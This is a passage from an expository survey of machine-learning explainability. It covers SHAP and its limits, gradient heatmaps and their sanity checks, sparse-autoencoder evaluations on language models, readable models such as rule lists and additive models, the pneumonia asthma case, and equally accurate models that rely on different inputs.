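The difficulty is in choosing how to vary the other inputs. The common, interventional version of SHAP draws their values without regard to the fixed inputs. An observational version draws them only from cases that match the fixed inputs. Suppose the bank also records each customer's branch, which its rule ignores, and that all northerners and nobody else use the northern branch. In the observational version, either the postcode or the branch is enough to show whether a customer is a northerner, so whichever is revealed first gets the full −24. Averaged over both orders, each gets −12, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the model penalises the branch.

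Interventional SHAP correctly gives the branch zero, but it does so by running the model on northerners who bank in the south, and there are none. This is harmless with the three-term rule, though a neural network's outputs for those imaginary customers could be almost anything. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study a simple setting in which two inputs are always equal. They prove that if a model is constant on each square of a grid and averages zero, anyone could change its SHAP scores by altering it only where no data lie, without changing any prediction on real data.

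### Inputs that matter only in combination

Dividing the output into one score per input also hides how inputs work together. Suppose a fraud alarm has two yes/no inputs, whether the card is foreign and whether the delivery address is foreign. It outputs 1 when exactly one of the two is foreign and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The average output is 0.5 overall, and it is also 0.5 among orders with a foreign card and among orders with a domestic card, since half of each group goes to a foreign address. The same holds for the address, so neither input alone changes the average output.

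Now take an order with a foreign card and a foreign address, written (1,1). The alarm outputs 0. Here *v* is 0.5 when nothing is fixed, 0.5 when either input is fixed, and 0 when both are. There are two possible orders of revealing the inputs, so the card's score is

φ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

and the address also gets −0.25. At (0,0), where both are domestic, the sums are identical and each input again scores −0.25. An inspector who compared the two explanations would find that a foreign card lowers the alarm and that a domestic card lowers it just as much.

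From the explanation for (1,1) alone, the inspector couldn't even tell that the inputs interact. Suppose another alarm outputs 1 minus half the number of foreign inputs. Its average output is also 0.5, and at (1,1) it also outputs 0, with scores of −0.25 and −0.25. But with a domestic card and the other input still foreign, the new alarm would output 0.5 and the original 1. With both inputs domestic, the new alarm would output 1 and the original 0.

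Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work out exactly what the scores leave out. Any model can be written as a sum of parts, with one part for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three and so on. An input's Shapley value is then

φᵢ = its own part + ½ of every pair it belongs to + ⅓ of every group of three + …

In the fraud alarm, neither input contributes anything on its own, but the pair contributes −0.5 at (1,1), which SHAP splits evenly between the two inputs. An input can also score zero while taking part in several strong interactions, if their contributions have opposite signs and cancel out.

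Bordt and von Luxburg also offer a remedy, *n*-Shapley values, which score every group of up to *n* inputs. With *n* = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values. With *n* = 2, the fraud alarm gets 0 for the card, 0 for the address and −0.5 for the pair, which correctly describes it. The main theorem concerns generalised additive models, or GAMs, which are sums of curves that each depend on one input or a small group of inputs. If the largest group in the model has *n* inputs, *n*-Shapley values recover the parts of the sum exactly. This holds for interventional SHAP however the inputs are related, and for observational SHAP if they are independent. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without interactions on travel data and ran a standard SHAP program on it, the scores for one input fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that input.

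A post hoc method can therefore be perfectly faithful, but the guarantee is strongest for the models that least need explaining. Jessica Hullman made this point in a blog post about von Luxburg's 2023 talk on the theorem. A GAM without interactions is already readable, while an explanation of a model with large interactions has to list them. With 100 inputs, there are 5,050 scores at *n* = 2 and 166,750 at *n* = 3. A model with 30 inputs that all interact can need more than a billion scores, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

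The scores also become hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated them for a checkerboard function, which consists of a single interaction, using up to a million samples. They could measure an interaction among three inputs precisely. With seven inputs, they could detect the interaction but not measure it well, and small samples produced spurious effects for smaller groups of inputs.

A model with large interactions can be hard to explain with one score per input but still easy to explain in another way. For example, one of the models tested classifies each case by looking up the most similar training examples. Its interactions were very large, yet anyone can follow its decisions by looking at the examples it used.

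### Following the slope

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. For a given case, they compute the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for every input, which is the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in that input. A neural network can compute all of these derivatives in one backward pass, so the method takes little compute even for an image with a million pixels. The inspector usually sees a heatmap in which the brightest pixels are the ones that the output is most sensitive to.

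Gradient explanations assume that the effect of a tiny change is a good guide to the effect of a large one, which can fail. Suppose the bank's model takes off a point for every £1,000 of debt, up to a maximum of 20 points. For an applicant who owes £25,000, the gradient for debt is zero because another pound makes no difference. The heatmap would leave debt dark even though the model took off 20 points for it. The same problem affects any model whose output changes in steps, such as a decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

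Integrated gradients, a popular variant, deals with this by adding up the slopes on the way from a neutral starting point *x*′, the baseline, to the case *x*:

score of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Starting from no debt, the slope is −1 for the first four-fifths of the way to £25,000 and zero after that. The average slope is therefore −0.8, and debt scores 25 × (−0.8) = −20, as it should. But someone has to choose the baseline, and if it is a black image, a black pixel has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, even if the model recognises a crow by its colour. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This makes the heatmaps cleaner, but someone has to choose how much noise to add.

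### Different scores for the same prediction

These methods can disagree even when none of them makes an error. For the fraud alarm at (1,1), each input gets the following score:

| Method | Score for each input |
|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.25 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0 |
| LIME, nearly all the weight on (1,1) and the two combinations that differ from it in one input | about −1 |
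| Gradient, if the network computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ | −1 |
| Gradient, if the network jumps from 0 to 1 instead | 0 |

The networks in the last two rows give identical outputs for all four possible orders. They differ only at input values between 0 and 1, which no order has. SHAP compares the order with an average one and splits the joint effect between the inputs. The narrow version of LIME approximates the effect of changing one input. An inspector who doesn't know which of these a tool measures could misinterpret the −0.25.

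Explanation algorithms often disagree in practice too. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which different algorithms gave widely different results, and in which a single algorithm's results depended heavily on its settings. According to Hullman, von Luxburg named SHAP and LIME as an example of algorithms that disagree, and added that slight changes to a model's parameters can greatly change its explanation. A lender that wants to hide its real reasons therefore has some choice about which explanation to give.

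This also limits Peters's check of whether several methods agree. In the fraud alarm, narrow LIME and one of the gradients agree on −1 only because they measure nearly the same thing. When two methods disagree, both may be correct.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmaps without having to decide which score is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

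Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still produced nearly the same maps, as did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. These maps still outlined the object and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't learn anything general from, and checked whether the maps differed from those of a properly trained network.

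These maps were highly plausible because people expect a bird classifier to use the outline of a bird. But an inspector who relied on them would approve sound and faulty classifiers at much the same rate, so passing the inspection would be no evidence that a classifier was sound. The test can show that a method is faulty but not that it is accurate, because a map that changes when the weights do depends on them somehow but may still describe them wrongly.

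### How many models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns even from a perfectly computed explanation. They begin with everything the inspector already knows, expressed as a set of models that might be the real one, such as all decision trees. Seeing the prediction for one case *x*₀ narrows the set to

*F*(predict) = the models that give this prediction at *x*₀

and seeing the explanation narrows it further to

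*F*(explain) = the models that give this prediction and this explanation at *x*₀

The explanation is *informative* if, on some random sample of other cases, the remaining models cannot produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before. Otherwise it is uninformative, and everything the inspector thought possible for other applicants is still possible.

Under this definition, the usual methods do badly when the set of possible models is large. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change to the function near *x*₀ can produce any gradient there without changing the predictions for everybody else. They become informative if the function's slope is bounded and can't change too quickly. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited.

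The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP averages over the whole range of the data. But the scores at *x*₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with *x*₀. When inputs are continuous, such cases are rare. Almost nobody else has exactly the same income, for example. A deep enough tree can treat these cases one way and all other cases another. The same holds for GAMs whose curves are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers GAMs exactly. SHAP gives the true height of the income curve at £40,000, but the curve may have a very different height at £40,001.

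Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations. Explanations that cover a whole region can help. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the *closest* case with a different answer, every nearer case has the same answer as *x*₀, which is informative even for very complex models. Practical tools search by trial and error and can't give this guarantee. Similarly, an "anchor", a rule such as "income above £50,000 and no debt", is informative for trees of any depth if every case it covers gets the same answer, but not if some fraction of them, however small, gets a different one.

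Under this strict standard, an explanation is informative only if it rules out some pattern of predictions with certainty, while people usually reason from what is likely. Training doesn't pick a tree at random from all conceivable trees, and the trees it produces probably don't contain tiny exceptions placed to spoil an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work. They accept that the methods are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and their results apply to tables of data rather than text or images. An informative explanation can still be too weak for the decision at hand.

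The theory does, however, show that an ordinary SHAP chart lacks background knowledge about which rules the model could be using. In the previous section, an explanation that named the postcode helped the inspector because there were only two candidate rules. A bank that publishes the depth of its decision tree along with the SHAP scores gives the inspector some of this knowledge. If the tree has to be shallow for the explanation to be worth much, it may be better to publish the tree itself, as Rudin argues for high-stakes decisions.

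### Sparse autoencoders

The tools described so far relate a model's output to its input. For large language models, researchers have recently put much of their effort into studying the calculations in between, looking for something more reliable than the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. For each word or part of a word a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated ideas. One hypothesis is that the network represents more ideas than there are numbers in the vector by assigning each idea a direction in the space of possible vectors and letting the directions overlap.

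A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions after the language model has been trained. It takes an activation vector *x*, computes a much longer list of values *z*ⱼ of which nearly all are zero, and uses them to rebuild the vector:

*x* ≈ *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The part that computes the *z*ⱼ is the encoder, and the directions *d*ⱼ make up the decoder. In the standard version, training minimises

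‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is a "feature". The inspector sees the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and a short label that another language model has written, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

People who explain a language model with a sparse autoencoder assume that if a set of directions rebuilds the model's activations well, using few at a time, the model itself uses those directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check this against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained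 about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth kind, which allows only a fixed number of active features, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, all four explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

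For a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random. One version had a frozen decoder, whose directions never moved from their random starting values. Another had a frozen encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version the directions could move a little, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction). Three of the tests gave these results for one common type of autoencoder:

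| | Variance explained | Identifying a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle test measures how accurately a single feature predicts a property of the text, such as its language. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test replaces one set of feature values with another, for example those for Paris with those for Tokyo. It then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

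The test closest to manual inspection evaluated the features' labels. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. Another used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature; half of them did. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Features with nearly random directions can evidently get labels that a person would find convincing and that predict when the feature is active.

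Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This claim is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two language models and several layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. The "soft-frozen" baseline is also only partly random, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 36% of its squared length come from training. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves under 10% for training, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so partial learning doesn't explain the whole result. They describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

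In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already given the language model random weights, much as in the 2018 heatmap test, and trained the autoencoder normally. In many settings, the feature labels and the autoencoder's reconstructions scored about as well as they did for a trained language model. Those features can't describe anything the random model has learned, since it has learned nothing. They may reflect patterns in the text that remain after it passes through a random network.

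Later work examined what these tests can establish. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite the frozen baselines as one reason to grade claims about features by strength. They point out that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well, and that a claim to explain the network's computation requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that two of the standard tests should be dropped because, at some settings, their scores fell during training, which would make an untrained autoencoder appear best. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports a similar result from 2026 experiments on image models. Some scores were much lower for untrained autoencoders than for trained ones, but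 one was nearly the same and one was higher.

Researchers can run a seemingly more direct test by switching a feature off and measuring how much the language model's predictions change. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that the result depends on where they measure it. They usually measure at the word where the feature is most active, but that word varies between autoencoders. Among six autoencoders that had the same starting values and differed only in details of training, the word was the same for about 14% of features in any two of them. Most of the apparent disagreement about which features mattered disappeared when Noël measured all six at the same words.

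Training makes a clear difference in some applications. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), trained features did significantly better than a random set of the same size in 16 of 17 comparisons, on tasks such as matching terms between languages. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen-decoder test to numerical summaries of satellite data. With 16 active features on one dataset, the frozen version explained 54% of the variance and the trained version explained 91.6%. But the autoencoders trained on the artificial data also rebuilt it well while missing most of the true directions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who are developing a rival approach, note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a feature can help rebuild an activation without being a unit that the model's computation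 uses. An inspector who finds a feature labelled "northern postcodes" in the bank's model would therefore still need to change that feature and see whether the lending decisions change.

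## Models restricted to a form people can read

The bank decided before training that its model would be a weighted sum of three inputs, and training only set the weights. The 30-point penalty an inspector reads is therefore the penalty the model applies, and nobody has to test whether the model really uses the postcode. The form of a model also determines the form of its explanation. In a list of rules, the explanation of an output is the first rule that applies to the case, and in a sum it is the size of each term. It is still uncertain whether such a model predicts well enough and whether people understand what they read.

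### Rule lists and scoring systems

Rudin gives an example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

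A 23-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule, which fully explains the prediction. An inspector can also see that a 24-year-old with the same record would get the opposite prediction, and can object to that.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

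The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without evaluating them. It took less than a minute on these records from Broward County, Florida. The list made errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret.

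A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0. Doctors have made hundreds of such scoring systems by hand. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression to whole numbers tends to give an inaccurate scoring system, so the program that produced this table searched for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each line it used.

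### Additive models

Points and straight lines are crude when a risk rises slowly and then quickly. GAMs, the generalised additive models of the previous section, can follow such a risk because their terms are curves. For the probability *p* of some event, a GAM has the form

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The left side is the log odds of the event, β₀ is a baseline, and training fits each curve *f*ⱼ to the data. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which an inspector sees as heat maps.

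Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitted a GAM with pairs to the records of pneumonia patients described earlier. Its curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50. It climbs slowly until the mid-sixties and then faster, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and levels off. The baseline is about −2.2, so if a patient's other terms sum to zero, the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^2.47), or about 8%, at age 45 and about 14% at age 86. The GAM shows the height of the curve at every age, whereas a SHAP score gives the height of such a curve only at one patient's age.

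The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest the first jump may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second may mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the fitting. They suspect the drop is overfitting, because very few patients were over 95. The curve shows exactly what the model does, but not which of these details are true of patients.

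Another curve exposed a fault in the data. Predicted risk hardly changed between heart rates of 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0.

### The pneumonia model

The asthma error dates from the mid-1990s, when a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a program that learned readable rules from one of the datasets produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, and their low risk depended on that care. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent such patients home.

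The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks, although it was less accurate. They knew how to correct how a network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without that input, but they couldn't find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

Two decades later the GAM also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but in a term that anyone could see and change. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. Editing the finished model also avoids retraining it without the asthma input. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining would change the curves of correlated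 inputs, which might then pick up some of the asthma effect.

A test score would not have shown that this repair was needed, because the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma term helped predict their deaths too. The repair required someone who knew that asthma is dangerous to override a pattern that the data supported.

Readers don't always notice such a pattern. In the GAM, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The 1990s project had readable models but had not recognised either problem.

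Readers who understand a curve can still disagree about what to do with it. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for redrawing a GAM's curves and used it with a doctor on the same pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, though they accepted that the true effect might be positive. They also removed the drop in risk after age 100, because they had no good evidence for it and feared that very old patients would miss out on care. This lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

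Seven data scientists then used the tool on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed flat until 8%, and then fell. Five said the initial rise made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five flattened it anyway. One wanted the score never to rise with debt, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debts. A third person kept the rise, and a fourth would have asked finance experts before changing it. One of those who flattened the curve also worried that anyone with such a tool could add whatever relationship they liked.

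### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

With a GAM, people at least argue about the curve that the model uses. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't guarantee even this. The argument has five steps:

1. A post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does.
2. If it matched the black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the black box and also readable, so nobody would need the black box.
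3. Therefore, wherever people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
4. People can't tell where. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either.
5. A readable model that predicts equally well avoids the problem, so people should use one for high-stakes decisions.

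The first three steps work well against surrogate models, but some explanations are not surrogates and can be much simpler than the model without being false. For example, "With an income of £55,000 you would have got the loan" describes the effect of one change to one application, and anyone who can run the bank's model can check it. Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that counterfactuals like this are true of the model, although they describe only a small part of its behaviour.

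Rudin also objects to explanations that leave a lot out. A heatmap, for example, shows which part of a photograph a network relies on but not what the network does with that part, so it may not explain why the network chose one label over another.

The fourth step overstates the problem with outputs, because a developer can run the surrogate and the black box on the same case and see whether it is among the 10% on which they disagree. But the two models can give the same output for different reasons, as Rudin's surrogate for a rearrest model shows.

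### In defence of approximate explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still produce scientific knowledge, as simplified models in science often do. Under what Oh calls bounded factivity, an explanation has to be true only within limits that its users acknowledge, and they must test the claims they draw from it.

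Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to detect the disease in images of pancreas tissue and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The results suggested that fat cells lay unusually close to the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances in micrometres and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, islets in patients with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

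This test, though, examined the tissue rather than the network, so its result would stand even if the attribution method had described the network wrongly and the researchers had been lucky. That makes it good support for using explanations to find hypotheses, which is all Oh sets out to defend. But an inspector who has to approve a model needs the explanation to be true of the model, and would have to test it by changing inputs and observing the output. Oh also concedes that the framework doesn't say how to measure whether an approximation is good enough.

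Oh argues, in reply to Rudin, that a readable model itself simplifies the world, so people who accept one should also accept an explanation that simplifies another model. But with an explained black box, the model may not match the world and the explanation may not match the model. A readable model has only the first problem, which test data can at least partly measure.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) makes a similar comparison with the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them but still explains how most gases behave. It argues that omitting a detail makes an explanation false only if that detail affects which change would have altered the outcome. By this standard, "your postcode" is a good explanation of the northern applicant's refusal and "too much debt" is a bad one.

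The standard is sensible but harder to apply to a neural network than to a gas. Chemists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures, but users of LIME seldom have a comparable list of when its explanations fail. The Cardiff post describes this as a reasonable concern and leaves it to further research.

### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

The last step of Rudin's argument requires a readable model that predicts as well as the black box. Rudin expects that the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data, often contains such a model.

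Rudin reasons that a finite dataset isn't enough to identify one best model, so many different models may come close. If these models are numerous and varied, a simpler function could probably approximate some of them well, and it would then also come close to the best. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and Rudin adds that such a simple model may be hard to find even if it exists. The conclusion also depends on how close is close enough. Rudin suggests accuracy within 5% of the best, but a loss of that size could be serious in a hospital.

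A quick check is to fit several kinds of model to the same data. If they are all about equally accurate, a simple one probably will be too. A commenter on a 2021 blog post by Jessica Hullman about uninterpretable models did this while predicting which parts of an electricity network might start fires. Logistic regression did just as well as models made of hundreds of decision trees.

There are also datasets on which a given readable form must fail. In the fraud alarm from the previous section, the output is 1 when exactly one of the card and the address is foreign. In any sum of a card term and an address term,

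output(1,1) + output(0,0) = output(1,0) + output(0,1)

because each side contains both possible card terms and both possible address terms. The alarm needs 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no such sum can reproduce it. The best fit gives 0.5 for every order, which is useless. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem here, but with interactions among many inputs the extra terms soon become unreadable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that GAMs pay for their interpretability on datasets where such interactions dominate.

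Medical records do not seem to be like that. Caruana and colleagues compared GAMs with two kinds of black box on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
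| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both types of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets in total. Neither type was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or more inputs, but this advantage shrank over time.

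The review covers problems that are small by today's standards. It counts datasets with at least 2,800 rows and networks with at least 150 parameters as large. The results also depended heavily on who ran the comparison. Differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation that the recorded characteristics of the datasets and networks didn't explain.

More restricted models tend to be less accurate. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) reports an average accuracy over 24 datasets of 82.7% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 79.2% for logistic regression. *FlagGAM* (2026), an additive model that builds each of its curves from simple rules, was competitive with other additive models at classification but less accurate than tree ensembles at predicting California house prices and wine quality.

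*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that beat readable models on nearly every dataset tested, though it only matched logistic regression on one. Its developers call the network interpretable too, but its readable parts are features from a sparse autoencoder, so it is interpretable only if those features describe what the network computes. If they do, making the network interpretable reduced its performance very little.

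Comparisons like these also leave out the improvements people make after reading a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting mistakes found in the data improved performance much more. For tables of meaningful inputs, a readable model often performs as well as an unreadable one or a few percentage points worse, and such corrections may make up the difference. Rudin doesn't extend this claim to rule lists for photographs, where deep networks have a large advantage and individual pixels mean nothing to a reader.

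### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The Rashomon set also creates a problem for anyone who wants a single reason for a decision. Suppose again that everyone in the north of the city uses the northern branch, and nobody else does. One rule takes 30 points off for a northern postcode, and another takes 30 points off for using the northern branch. Both rules are readable, and they give every existing customer the same score. But the reason given to a refused applicant would be their postcode under the first rule and their branch under the second. The scores would differ only for someone who moved into or out of the north and kept their old branch.

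Thackshanaramana measured how often models that make the same prediction rank the inputs differently, using XGBoost, three other tree-based models and logistic regression. For each dataset, the study kept the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% on average. It ranked the inputs by their SHAP scores for each model and compared the rankings for every pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

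Some of the disagreements would matter to the people concerned. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age. In an income dataset, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag logistic regression but not XGBoost, although both made the same predictions for the people in question.

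Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, and cites a test in which two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The study also computed SHAP values exactly for the trees but approximately for logistic regression. When it used LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The explanations clearly differ, but it is less certain how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

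Models of the same type can also base their predictions on different things. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares neural networks whose training differed only in random details, such as their starting weights. Networks that performed almost equally well and gave an image the same label often relied on different parts of it.

Each of these explanations can be true of its own model, so they conflict only if someone takes them as the reason why a defendant is dangerous or a borrower unreliable. Reading one model is therefore also weak evidence about another. Because the rule-learning program had learned the asthma rule, the researchers in the 1990s assumed that their neural networks had too. They were probably right, but a network could have made similar predictions from other inputs.

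The same problem affects tests of explanation tools. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers two linear models that make mostly the same predictions but give their inputs different weights. A test that compares every explanation with one fixed answer gives the best score to the same explanation for both models, so the test must be wrong about at least one of them.

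Thackshanaramana proposes computing the average correlation between several models' explanations of a case before reporting any of them. When the average across four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. This helps someone who wants to know whether the data point to one reason, but not an inspector who has to judge a particular model. If the bank deploys the rule that uses branches, what the other models use doesn't affect its customers.

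Rudin sees the variety of good models as an advantage, because experts can add requirements until they get a model that makes sense to them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise treat it as an opportunity to choose a model that is also fair or robust. A common-sense check is most useful when several models fit the data equally well. In the stars and moons example, test scores couldn't distinguish the shape rule from the position rule, but a person who could read both would immediately choose the correct one. The choice is riskier when nobody knows the right answer, because experts will tend to pick the model that matches their beliefs, and the data can't correct them if every candidate fits equally well.

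### Readable to whom

Rudin's alternative also depends on people being able to read the models. Lipton doubts this even for linear models, since one with enough inputs is harder to understand than a compact neural network. Caruana and colleagues faced this difficulty with their second GAM, which had 4,456 terms. They examined only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and acknowledged that six terms give an incomplete picture. For one patient, all six were drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy, which suggested a cancer that wasn't responding to treatment. The terms were exact, unlike LIME's estimates, but the inspector still saw only a small selection.

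A short model can still be unreadable if its individual terms are complicated. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps for pairs of inputs in many GAMs are so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts each heat map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as a GAM without pairs and close to GAMs with unrestricted pairs. Making the heat maps readable may therefore mean accepting a small loss of accuracy.

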